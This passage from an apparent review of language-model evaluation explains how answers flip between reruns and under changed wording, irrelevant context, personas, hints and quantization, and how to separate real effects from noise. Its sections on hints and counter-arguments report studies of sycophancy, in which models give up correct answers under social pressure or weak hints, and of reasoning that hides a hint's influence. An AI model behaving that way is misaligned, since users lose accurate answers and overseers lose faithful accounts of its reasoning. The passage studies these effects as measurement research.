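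These figures are an imperfect measure of random variation between runs, because an agent that fails a task twice skips the rest of the project, so one early failure can count as many flips. In one project, all seven tasks that the agent passed in one run counted as failures in the other. The feedback can also affect first attempts indirectly, because an agent that uses it to pass an early task on the second attempt can reach later ones. Still, results also varied widely on projects for which Yang and colleagues had switched the feedback off. In one of them, the agent completed half the tasks in one run and none in the other.

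Singh and Vempati (2026), in *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, asked models to write commands and data records for particle-physics software and graded the outputs with fixed code. They ran ten models five times on 28 tasks. In 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task (17.5%), the five grades were not all the same. Five runs have more chances to disagree than two, so the equivalent flip rate for a single pair of runs is lower, between 7% and 10.5%. Task length is one possible reason for this high rate, but random sampling probably contributed too, because the models ran at their default settings instead of temperature 0. In addition, one wrong value in a critical field is enough to fail an otherwise correct output.

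### Flips that come from the grader

Rane could rule out the grader as a cause of flips because ordinary programs checked every answer. When a language model does the grading, its verdict on the same text can change from run to run. Ayyagari tested three more judges in the same way as Gemini 2.5 Pro in the previous section, keeping the replies and the judges' versions fixed. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.57% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5.16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On another benchmark, Sonnet 4.5's rate was close to 10%. The true rates may be higher, because Ayyagari did not prevent the service from returning stored verdicts.

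Some grading failures come from truncated output rather than poor judgement. In a pilot study, Ayyagari could not get a verdict from about 24% of Gemini's responses as a judge, because they reached the length limit before the verdict appeared. Requiring a fixed output format almost eliminated the problem.

Choosing the better of two replies is more ambiguous than checking a short answer against a key, so these flip rates may be too high for ordinary benchmark grading. But if a judge with a 5% flip rate graded replies whose correctness flips 1.7% of the time, and the two kinds of flip were independent, about 6.5% of grades would flip between runs with nothing changed.

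### Why total scores can stay steady

Other tests suggest that reruns hardly matter. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 on 993 questions about Scrum, a method for organizing software teams. They ran each model five times with each of three prompts. The best and worst of the five runs differed by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. Singh and Vempati's average scores were also steady, with a typical standard deviation of 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, Ayyagari found the same models in the top three and the top five in all ten runs, but with the two Sonnet judges, one or other of these groups changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs.

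Totals can stay steady even when many answers flip. A flip rate of 1.72% on Rane's items is about 58 flips. If each flip is equally likely to go either way, the two totals will typically differ by about eight items (the square root of 58), or 0.2 percentage points. Vilar and colleagues do not report flips by item, but their largest standard deviation, 0.58 points, would be expected if about 7% of the questions flipped independently between any two runs.

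Rankings of closely matched systems are less reliable. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran each combination of model, reasoning method and task 30 times. On HotpotQA, where each question requires several facts, the best reasoning method beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of paired runs. Scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7. Differences between whole runs accounted for only about 1% of the variation in item scores, but about a quarter of the variation was unexplained, and this would include any items that flipped independently of one another.

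### From a floor to an effect

Rerunning an unchanged setup measures only the noise floor. To measure the effect of a new prompt or model version, a tester has to run it on the same items and compare the flip rate with the noise floor for the same model, server and grader. A flip rate of 3.4% is about twice the noise floor for Rane's small model but would be unremarkable for a web-development agent.

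Subtracting only the old setup's floor can also mislead. Suppose a change moves an item's success probability from p to q. One run before the change and one after it disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the old floor, 2p(1 − p), leaves (q − p)(1 − 2p). For an item with p = 0.5 this is zero, however large the change. For an item that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 it is negative, because the model has become steadier. The remedy is to measure the floor under both setups and subtract the average:

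p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

Averaged over the benchmark, the excess flip rate is the mean squared shift in success probability, which is zero only if no item shifted. If the treaty item falls from 0.90 to 0.40, the two floors are 0.18 and 0.48, the expected flip rate between setups is 0.58, and the excess over the average of the floors is 0.25. The calculation requires at least two runs under each setup. Squaring removes the direction of each shift, so a tester still has to compare the accuracies to tell improvement from decline.

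## Changes of wording and irrelevant context

A polite phrase, a reworded question or a block of meaningless text gives a model no information about the answer, so none of these should change its probability of answering correctly. Several experiments include enough repeated runs to test this on individual questions. In these experiments, the probability rises or falls by a large amount on some questions, while average accuracy usually changes little.

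### A hundred runs per question

Meincke and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at temperature 0, running each question 100 times under each of four prompts. Both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, but the design is still useful because 100 independent runs estimate an item's success probability to within about 10 percentage points.

One study compared GPT-4o's success rate on each question under two prompts, "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question", and listed the ten largest differences in each direction. On one question, the success rate was 61 percentage points higher with one prompt, and on another it was 63 points higher with the other prompt. The smallest of the 20 differences was 22 points. A tester who ran the first of these questions once under each prompt would miss the 61-point difference 31% to 39% of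 the time, because both answers would be right or both would be wrong.

All 20 differences have p-values below 0.01, but Meincke and colleagues picked the most extreme of 198 questions and did not correct the p-values for this selection. If the prompts had no effect, about two of 198 p-values would still fall below 0.01. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.00025, or 3.66 standard errors. Seventeen of the 20 differences pass this threshold, and the two largest are 8.7 and 9.3 standard errors.

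This calculation treats the 100 runs as independent, which is doubtful at temperature 0, given Rane's reruns. If the 100 runs were only as informative as 25 independent ones, every difference would be half as many standard errors, and only the two largest would pass. Some of the shifts are therefore almost certainly real, but it is uncertain how many.

Very little of this appears in the totals. When all 100 answers to a question had to be right, GPT-4o passed the same share of questions with both prompts. When 51 right answers were enough, the shares differed by 4 points, which was not significant. GPT-4o mini's shares differed by a significant 6.6 points under the 51-answer rule (p = 0.006). But this was the only significant result in 18 comparisons among the three prompts other than the baseline, and the chance of at least one p-value that low in 18 comparisons by luck is roughly 10%.

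The baseline prompt made the models' right answers more consistent, but it didn't increase the number of questions they usually got right. Their pass rate under the all-100 rule was 7 to 15 percentage points higher with this prompt than with any other, while their pass rate under the 51-answer rule was about the same.

### Meaningless text before the question

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested newer models with text that could not plausibly help or mislead them. They generated random strings of three to eight letters, removed any that resembled common English words, and joined the rest into ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each. They placed one of these before a benchmark question.

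Eight models answered up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; GPQA Diamond; Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields; and SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Each model answered every question 20 times without context and twice with each of the ten contexts, at temperature 1. Most models ran without reasoning, and the rest used their lowest reasoning setting.

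For each item i, Δᵢ is the success rate with the contexts minus the success rate without them. Zhang and colleagues define *instability* as the average size of this change over all N items, regardless of direction:

Instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

Taking absolute values stops gains and losses from cancelling, but it also makes random variation look like an effect. If an item has a success probability of 0.5 and context has no effect on it, the success rates in two sets of 20 runs will still differ by about 13 percentage points on average.

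To estimate how much instability arises this way, Zhang and colleagues used a bootstrap, a method that draws repeated samples from existing data. For each item, they drew one set of grades to represent the baseline and ten more to represent the contexts, all from the 20 runs without context. They calculated the instability of this simulated experiment, repeated the procedure 1,000 times, and subtracted the average, or noise floor, from the observed instability. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, the observed instability was 9.5 points and the noise floor was 4.6, which leaves 4.9. For Mistral Large 3, the figures were 13.9 and 2.6, which leaves 11.3.

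The table gives the corrected results for these two models. The last column shows the average drop in success rate, also corrected for noise, among the 10% of items that the contexts harmed most.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without context | Change in accuracy (points) | Instability (points) | Fall in worst-hit tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
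| GPT-5.5, GPQA Diamond | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 12.9% | 0.0 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5, SimpleQA Verified | 50.0% | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Mistral Large 3, MMLU-Pro | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA Diamond | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, Humanity's Last Exam | 5.1% | 0.0 | 2.7 | 12.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, SimpleQA Verified | 28.7% | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |

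In 21 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy changed by no more than one point. Shifts in random directions would produce such small changes. If 50 of 500 items each moved by 50 points, up or down at random, the average would typically change by 0.7 points.

Picking out the worst-hit tenth can overstate the fall because of regression to the mean, so Zhang and colleagues also chose the tenth from one half of the runs and measured the fall in the other half. The falls did not shrink, and were 12 points on MMLU-Pro and 16 on GPQA Diamond for GPT-5.5, and 52 and 62 points for Mistral Large 3.

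The affected items differ from model to model. On MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, the average correlation between two models' shifts was 0.00. Noise cannot explain this result, because two halves of the same model's MMLU-Pro runs had an average correlation of 0.73. With that much noise, a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still appear as at least 0.22. The shifts also did not depend on whether three language models judged a question ambiguous. A tester therefore cannot use the question alone or another model's results to predict which items will shift.

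The model's own uncertainty is a better guide to how much added context will shift its success rate on an item. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty as s(1 − s), where s is the success rate without context. It correlated at 0.21 with the squared size of the shift, about half the highest correlation possible with such noisy measurements, but hardly at all with the direction. Probabilities near 0.5 are more sensitive to change, but this does not explain the correlation, which was just as strong on a log-odds scale that removes the effect. An item that a model answers inconsistently therefore tends to shift more, but is about as likely to improve as to get worse.

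Zhang and colleagues also had a language model compare right and wrong replies from GPT-5.4 on items that shifted by more than 20 points. On SimpleQA, it attributed nearly all the differences to a false fact in the wrong reply. These were failures of recall, since the weights had not changed. On MMLU-Pro, most of the errors that the contexts introduced were calculation mistakes.

Random web pages and earlier questions and answers also caused shifts, including in some of the same items as the pseudo-words. Ten tokens of pseudo-words were enough to cause shifts, but mostly in different items from those that shifted with 10,000 tokens. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between the two sets of shifts was 0.08.

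Reasoning makes models steadier. When GPT-4.1 wrote out its steps, its instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro and from 3.1 to 1.7 on SimpleQA. A low level of reasoning also made GPT-5.4 considerably steadier, though higher levels did not reliably help further. Since many current models reason by default, irrelevant text probably affects them less in ordinary use than the table shows.

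### Rewording the question

Paraphrases change a question's wording but are meant to keep its meaning. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, then gave the originals and paraphrases to 34 models. On average, a model's answer changed across the six wordings on 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

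These figures are hard to interpret as flip rates. A change from one wrong answer to another counts as inconsistency but does not alter the grade. Lunardi and colleagues also did not rerun any wording, so it is unknown how often answers change when the wording stays the same. Six of the models scored about 24%, no better than guessing among four options. Their nearly identical scores suggest that they gave the same option every time, which counts as perfect consistency.

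The ranking of the models hardly changed with the wording, but most models did worse on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original wording than on random mixtures of wordings, and only one scored lower. Lunardi and colleagues suspect the models had seen the original questions in training. Errors in the paraphrases could also lower the scores, since a question that has lost part of its meaning is harder to answer correctly.

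The study of accessibility by Faghih and colleagues checked its paraphrases more strictly. Two language models and a separate program for comparing meanings had to accept each one, and human annotators agreed with the outcome on 97% to 98% of the pairs they examined. The original wording had at most a small advantage over these paraphrases. Across five benchmarks, average accuracy on the original wording ranged from 0.6 points below the average over all wordings to 2.3 points above.

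Many individual questions were nevertheless *brittle*, Faghih and colleagues' term for questions that a model answers correctly in some wordings and wrongly in others. For the median model, 55% of questions were brittle on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, 37% on MMLU and about 20% on GSM8K. Only 6% were brittle on the original SimpleQA, because most models failed nearly every question in every wording.

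Some of this variation is noise. When Faghih and colleagues reran 6,596 wordings of the GSM8K questions with greedy decoding on four model setups, between 1.2% and 2.3% of grades flipped. Because each question has several wordings, these flips changed the measured accessibility of 5.5% to 11.6% of the questions.

A smaller experiment separates wording from noise more directly. Four models answered each of seven wordings of every question five times at temperature 0.7, on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers received different grades significantly more often when the wordings differed than when they were the same. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, this happened 17.2% of the time with different wordings and 6.6% with the same wording. By the formula in the previous section, the difference of 0.106 is the mean squared difference in success probability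 between two wordings. Its square root is about 0.33, so the success probabilities for two wordings of the same question typically differed by about 33 points.

A model's grade on a benchmark's original wording can therefore misrepresent how it usually does on the question. The median model's grade on the original wording differed from its grade on most wordings for 11% of MMLU questions and 15% of TruthfulQA questions. The original grade was sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Of the GSM8K questions that the median model failed in their original wording, it got 64% right in at least one other wording and 28% right in most wordings. In such cases, failing the original is weak evidence that the model can't solve the problem.

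Repeating one wording does not show how much a model's answers depend on wording. In the same experiment, the chance that all five attempts succeeded was up to 11.3 points lower with five different wordings than with one wording repeated.

### Professions and personas

The travel-agent prompt in the treaty example gives the model a persona. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) describes the effects of personas on multiple-choice accuracy in earlier research as small and hard to predict. It also mentions one 2026 study in which expert personas made models worse at retrieving knowledge.

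In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) compared five system prompts on Gemini 3.8 Flash. The baseline was "You are a helpful assistant". The matched profile was a long set of working instructions for a profession that suited the question, such as a neurologist or an organic chemist. The other prompts were the profile's opening sentence alone, a general guide to scientific rigour, and a profile from an unrelated field. Across nine sets of science questions totalling 4,488 items, average accuracy was 0.6 points lower with the matched profile than with the baseline (95% interval −1.5 to +0.2). Kassis works for the company that published the profiles, which had an interest in finding a benefit.

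On SuperGPQA, a collection of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, 77 of 1,193 items (6.5%) were graded differently under the baseline and the matched profile. Of these, 43 were correct only under the profile and 34 only under the baseline. Replacing the matched profile with the unrelated one changed the grades of 60 items, 30 in each direction.

Kassis also ran a subset of 280 items three times, and two runs of the *same* prompt disagreed on 7.4% of items for the baseline and 7.1% for the profile. The profile, several thousand tokens of professional instructions, therefore flipped no more answers than a rerun did. Without this control, all 77 flips would have looked like effects of the profile.

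The subset is small, so this does not rule out an effect of the profile on some items. The data are compatible with an excess flip rate of up to about two points, which could arise, for example, if 8% of items had shifted by 50 points each. But nobody could identify those items from a single run under each prompt, because random flips would outnumber the flips that the profile caused.

### Whether grading creates the shifts

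Some apparent effects of wording come from the way testers score replies. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions, the option labels and the requested answer format. Traditional scoring methods either searched the reply for an expected pattern or ignored the reply and compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. The paper compared these methods with scoring by a language model that read each reply and judged whether it meant the same as the correct answer.

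On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under traditional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when the language model judged the answers. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts is an artefact of evaluation. The two methods gave similar results on mathematics problems, where the traditional method used software that recognizes equivalent expressions.

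Hua and colleagues' objection is strong against claims about average accuracy, but their own data show that it does not rule out item-level shifts. For each benchmark, people graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Overall, 27% of the questions were graded right under some templates and wrong under others. For Gemma 2 on GPQA Diamond, the share was 48%. Hua and colleagues used greedy decoding without reruns, so random variation contributed to these figures. However, if 2% of grades flip between any two runs, at most about 11% of questions will have mixed grades after 12 runs.

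The objection is strongest against Lunardi and colleagues, who took the model's single most probable token as its answer. A weak model that began its reply with anything other than an option number would have failed, whatever it wrote next. Meincke and colleagues do not explain how they extracted answers, so a parsing error could have caused any one of the shifts they report. Parsing errors are less likely to explain the overall pattern, because large differences occurred in both directions. If the program had trouble reading replies to one of the two prompts, that prompt should have scored lower on most of the affected questions.

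The other experiments are less vulnerable to grading errors. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to grade every reply, and it would have had to misgrade the same items repeatedly to produce shifts that reappeared in both halves of the runs. Kassis used fixed rules, but the user's message always specified the answer format, and at most 0.1% of SuperGPQA replies failed to follow it.

On Kassis's first attempt, 27.9% of SuperGPQA requests with the short baseline prompt failed because of provider errors, compared with 1.2% of requests with the matched profile. Counting these failures as wrong answers would have given the profile a lead of 17.6 points. After retries, the lead was 0.8 points. The two other long prompts failed about as rarely as the matched profile, so the difference in failure rates was not due to professional knowledge.

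### Prompts that do move the average

Average accuracy changes in some cases. In the irrelevant-context experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA Diamond. Even if the shifts were spread over the items in the least favourable way, the loss would be about four standard errors and the gain about three. These look like real effects on accuracy, although the added text was irrelevant to the questions.

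Geißler, Bien and colleagues (2025), in *From Canonical to Complex*, found a wider spread with instructions that told GPT-4o how to work. They ran 17 prompts three times each on 33 thermodynamics questions. Average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, and each average had a standard error of about 3 points. Even if all 17 prompts were equally good, the best and worst would typically be about 10 points apart, so more than half of the 18-point range could be luck, though the rest is probably real. The weaker prompts included one that asked the model to eliminate options and one that discouraged reasoning, which are bigger changes than adding a polite phrase. Still, 18 points is only six of the 33 questions, too few to show that the same prompts would do better or worse in thermodynamics generally.

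Damaging the wording also lowered accuracy. In ten runs per version, Geißler and colleagues measured 52% on the original questions and 41% on versions with severe spelling and punctuation errors, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. The model scored 40% to 43% on loosely written versions, but some of these had lost precise terms that a reader would need, so the model had less information.

A prompt can also lower accuracy by using up an agent's token limit. Kassis gave an agent 60 bioinformatics problems, three times with the baseline prompt and three times with a bioinformatician's profile. The agent solved 56.7% with the baseline and 46.7% with the profile. The software resent the whole profile at every step, and this counted towards a fixed token limit. With the profile, 88 of 180 attempts ran out of tokens or time, compared with 61 of 180 without it. In the first round, the attempts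 that finished within the limits succeeded 87.9% of the time with the profile and 87.8% without it.

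## Hints and counter-arguments that push toward a particular answer

When a prompt favours a particular option, a tester can predict which way an answer will flip if the prompt works, whereas irrelevant text shifts a model's answers in unpredictable directions. If the travel-agent prompt also contained the line "A colleague thinks the answer is (D)", a switch from C to D would be much better evidence that the prompt had an effect than a switch from C to A.

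### Arguments for a wrong option

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) measured how often models give up a correct answer after reading an argument against it. They took 2,052 questions from all 57 subjects of MMLU and had each model write arguments of one to ten sentences for the wrong options. In a new session, they asked the same model the question. If it answered correctly, they showed it one of the arguments, introduced only as reasoning that supports another choice, and asked again. They left out phrases such as "I think you're wrong" to measure the argument's effect without social pressure.

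A second version included a note that the model itself had produced the reasoning in an earlier session when asked the same question. The note was misleading because the model had written the argument on instruction.

| Model | Flips, anonymous argument | Flips, argument attributed to the model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | +4.6 |
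| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | +18.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | +7.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | +2.9 |

Six of the seven models are open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and all seven ran with reasoning switched off, though the paper calls them frontier models. The length of the argument made little difference on average.

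The note about authorship raised the flip rate of every model, by 7.1 points on average. The questions and arguments were the same in both versions, so random flips would affect both about equally and cannot explain the difference. The note added no information about the subject of the question. The extra flips therefore came from the model's supposed earlier opinion, not from the content of the argument.

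The flip rates include some random flips, because they count every wrong final answer and do not subtract the flips that would occur if the question were repeated without an argument. As a rough estimate from the formulas for repeated runs, the share of right answers that would be wrong in a second run is (1 − μ)(1 − r), which is 5% for a model with 80% accuracy and r = 0.75. The arguments therefore probably caused most of the flips, even for Qwen3.5 35B.

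Flip rates also varied by subject, from 21% in elementary mathematics to 81% in moral disputes. Eight of the ten most stable subjects were in science, technology or mathematics, where a model can often check an argument by calculation. When Nikeghbal and colleagues used arguments written by other models, the choice of challenged model explained 77% of the variance in flip rates, and the choice of writer only 12%. They raised flip rates by up to 23.6 points by choosing the most effective argument for each question. However, they measured effectiveness on these same seven models, so the gain might be smaller against others.

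### Repeated doubt

A user can also express doubt without favouring any option. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) followed each question with the same short prompt, repeated for nine turns. The table shows the accuracy of two models, both now old, on 2,985 mathematics word problems at the first turn and at the worst later turn.

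| Repeated prompt | GPT-4.1 nano | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| "Think again" | 30.3% → 24.6% | 40.7% → 30.1% |
| "Are you sure?" | 31.6% → 26.8% | 41.4% → 36.4% |
| "You are wrong" | 31.5% → 19.1% | 41.0% → 29.1% |

Picking the worst of nine turns exaggerates the declines somewhat. But when He and colleagues repeated 500 questions to Gemini nine times without expressing any doubt, accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 2.8 points.

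On Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-4.1 nano started at about 10%, the same prompts raised accuracy by about two points. He and colleagues describe both results with a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each change depends only on the current state. If a is the chance that a right answer becomes wrong on the next turn, and b the chance that a wrong answer becomes right, accuracy approaches b / (a + b) regardless of where it started. With a = 6% and b = 2%, for example, accuracy would fall from 41% or rise from 10% toward 25%. Accuracy can therefore decline under repeated doubt because the model switches answers at a steady rate, without losing any knowledge.

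### Separating hint-driven switches from random ones

In hint experiments, the prompt suggests an answer before the model answers. Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) to test whether models mention a hint in their written reasoning when it has influenced their answer. The test requires knowing whether the hint influenced the answer.

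Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open models on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint, worded somewhat more explicitly. Each hint pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option, and Young counted it as influential if the model's answer changed to that option. By this measure, the models followed 20% to 45% of hints.

Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some of these switches were random. The weakest hint, which moved the target option to position A, counted as influential in 186 of 5,976 runs (3%). Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that randomness and sensitivity to the prompt made models switch answers about 1% to 5% of the time, so much of that 3% could be noise. The strongest hint, which presented the answer as the result of unauthorized access to the answer key, counted as influential in 54% of runs,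 far more than noise could produce.

A tester can estimate the random part from switches to options that the hint did *not* favour. Take questions with n options that the model answered correctly without a hint, and add a hint toward a randomly chosen wrong option. Let h be the share of answers that switch to the hinted option, and o the share that switch to any of the other n − 2 wrong options. Random switches have no reason to favour the hinted option, so about o / (n − 2) of the answers should switch to it by chance:

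Hint-driven share = h − o / (n − 2)

Suppose a model correctly answers 1,000 history questions with four options each. With hints, 200 answers switch to the hinted option and 30 to one of the two other wrong options. Those 30 switches average 15 per option, so about 15 of the 200 switches to the hinted option are random, and the hint caused the other 185, or 18.5% of the 1,000 answers. If only 15 answers had switched to the hinted option, the estimate would be zero.

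The tester needs to choose the hinted option at random. If the tester always hinted at the most tempting wrong answer, such as 1529 for the treaty, random switches would favour that answer too, and the formula would count them as effects of the hint.

The formula also overestimates the effect slightly, because a successful hint draws answers away from the other wrong options too. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured this with 200 to 500 runs per condition on three small reasoning models. They added lines such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", or the same with "my friend" or "my dog". On average, a given hint multiplied the odds of the hinted option by the same factor across most of the range of starting probabilities. The ratios between the other options' probabilities stayed nearly the same. The professor hint had the largest effect,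 and the friend and dog hints had almost identical effects.

If each of three wrong options has a probability of 5% and a hint multiplies the odds of one of them by seven, that option's probability rises to 26.9% and the other two fall to 3.8% each. The formula gives an effect of 23.1 points, which is 1.2 points more than the true increase of 21.9.

Rerunning the questions without a hint avoids this error because it directly measures how often answers switch at random. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) includes such reruns, and the shifts caused by influence were about 5 to 14 times as large as the differences between two baselines. Another solution is to ask open-ended questions, as *CRoS* (2026) does, because a model is unlikely to guess the hinted wrong answer.

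Counting every wrong answer as a success for the hint can greatly overstate how often models follow it. In *PROOF* (2026), adversarial versions of the questions made between 9% and 79% of correct answers wrong, but the rate of switching to a falsely hinted label ranged from 0.04% to 28%. Many of the answers that became wrong switched to some other option. The flip rates in *Who Flips?* may also include wrong answers that the argument did not support.

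### Influence without lost knowledge

Once a tester has these totals for the whole set of questions, they can also estimate how likely it is that the hint caused any single switch to the hinted option. In the history example, that probability is 185 out of 200, or 92.5%. If 25 answers had switched to the hinted option and 30 to the others, it would be only 40%.

A flip after a hint is evidence that the hint influenced the answer, but it reveals very little about the model's knowledge. The weights are the same with and without the hint, and the model had just answered the question correctly. Sometimes the incorrect reply even contains the right answer. In an example from Chua and Evans, a model had to name the culture once known as the temple-mound builders. It reasoned that the Mississippian culture, the correct answer, fitted best, but then chose another option, deferring to a Stanford professor's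 opinion.

Changing an answer can also be reasonable. Suppose a model gives 1494 a probability of 60% and 1529 a probability of 30%. A professor who is right 70% of the time, and otherwise equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options, recommends 1529. By Bayes' rule, the probability of 1529 rises to 75%, so the model should switch, even though 1494 is correct. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore distinguishes between giving up a correct answer without new information and correcting a wrong one after seeing relevant evidence. *Are You Sure?* (2023), an early experiment with expressions of doubt, notes that a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score for stability, but users would probably not want it.

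Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found that models changed their answers to arithmetic problems both with and without visible recalculation. When a user challenged its answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation and gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually switched without showing any new calculation. When the user stated the opposite answer as an opinion, Haiku gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

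Much of the switching is hard to justify as a response to evidence. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues told models that the source of a hint was right 25% of the time, which is no better than chance with four options, or never right. Both models they tested this way still became more likely to choose the hinted answer.

### Whether the abandoned answer was weakly held

Someone could object that a model that really knew the treaty's date would not change its answer because of an irrelevant hint, such as a dog's opinion. On this view, the flip shows that the knowledge was weak from the start, not that it was lost.

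There is good evidence for part of this. In *Who Flips?*, models hedged more in their first replies to questions on which they later flipped. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to each question 50 or 100 times before suggesting a new, wrong option. Models generally switched more often on questions where their samples had disagreed. A hint that multiplied an option's odds by a constant would produce this pattern. If the hint multiplies the odds by seven, an option with a probability of 50% rises to 88%, while one with a probability of 1% rises only to 7%.

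But models also abandon answers that they give every time. On questions where all 50 of GPT-5.4's samples gave the same answer, it still switched to the new option in 5.5% to 16.6% of cases, depending on the subject. Where the samples differed, it switched in 16.3% to 29.9% of cases. Fifty matching samples rule out guessing, though another answer could still have a probability of up to 6%.

Huang and Zhang found the same on 240 moral questions, using a control that repeated the conversation without the user's objection. On questions where all 21 samples had agreed, a fairly confident opposing opinion raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate of switching by 17.5 points. Claude Opus 5's rate did not change, even on questions where its samples had disagreed. These questions have no answer key, so the result is about how firmly models hold a verdict rather than whether they know a fact.

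How far a model moves also depends on the kind of pressure. Huang and Zhang ranked ten models by how far they moved when a user stated an opposing opinion, and again when a user disputed the answer without proposing another. With free replies, the average correlation between the two kinds of ranking was −0.01. When models had to answer yes or no, it rose to between 0.34 and 0.65, depending on the calculation. If flips mainly reflected how weakly a model held its answers, the same models should give way under both kinds of pressure. Flip rates under pressure therefore depend heavily on how a model responds to a particular kind of objection, and a tester cannot infer the strength of the model's knowledge from them.

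## Changed weights: compressed copies, new versions and further training

Developers change a model's weights when they compress it to make it cheaper to run, train it further or release a new version. A flip after such a change can reflect a real change in stored knowledge, which a new prompt or a persuasive hint cannot cause. But many of these flips come from close choices between answers, lucky guesses or a new style of reply.

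### Compressed copies

Quantization, a common form of compression, stores each weight with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to one of them.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) proposed flips as a measure of how far compression changes a language model. They compared six quantization schemes on chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families. The compressed copies were within about 2 percentage points of the originals in accuracy, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Harder tests had more flips. Under one 4-bit scheme, 8% to 16% of answers flipped on MMLU, compared with 3% to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense.

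Some of these flips would have occurred without compression. When Kübler and colleagues reran an uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B with the same command, 1.3% of its grades flipped, and up to 2.8% flipped when they moved it to different hardware or software.

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured the effect of compression and the noise floor on the same questions. They used two models that choose one option from a fixed set, Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) and Clef (27 billion). The table shows how often the chosen option changed on 2,400 questions from 12 public benchmarks, including changes from one wrong option to another.

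| What differed between the two runs | Clef-flash | Clef |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of the same server | 0–0.83% | 0–0.92% |
| Serving software | 0.25–0.33% | 0.54–0.67% |
| Batch size | 0.33% | 0.62% |
| Kernel | 0.42% | 0.58% |
| 8-bit copy instead of 16-bit | 0.88–2.12% | 1.04–1.62% |
| 4-bit copy instead of 16-bit | 5.79% | 3.50–5.67% |

Every 4-bit copy changed clearly more answers than any source of noise did. For the 8-bit copies, the conclusion depends on which noise floor is used. One 8-bit copy of Clef-flash changed 21 answers. Compression probably caused all of these changes, because the copy ran on llama.cpp, which exactly reproduced all 2,400 of the uncompressed model's results after a restart. Restarting a 4-bit copy changed a similar number of answers, 20, but that copy ran on different software.

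Blagojevich and Sunderland also compared the copies with the originals on all 31,275 questions. The table shows the results for two 4-bit formats, Q4_K_M and NVFP4. The last column, added here, divides the net change by its standard error, which is the square root of the number of flips if each flip is equally likely to go either way.

| 4-bit copy | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong | Net change | Net change in standard errors |
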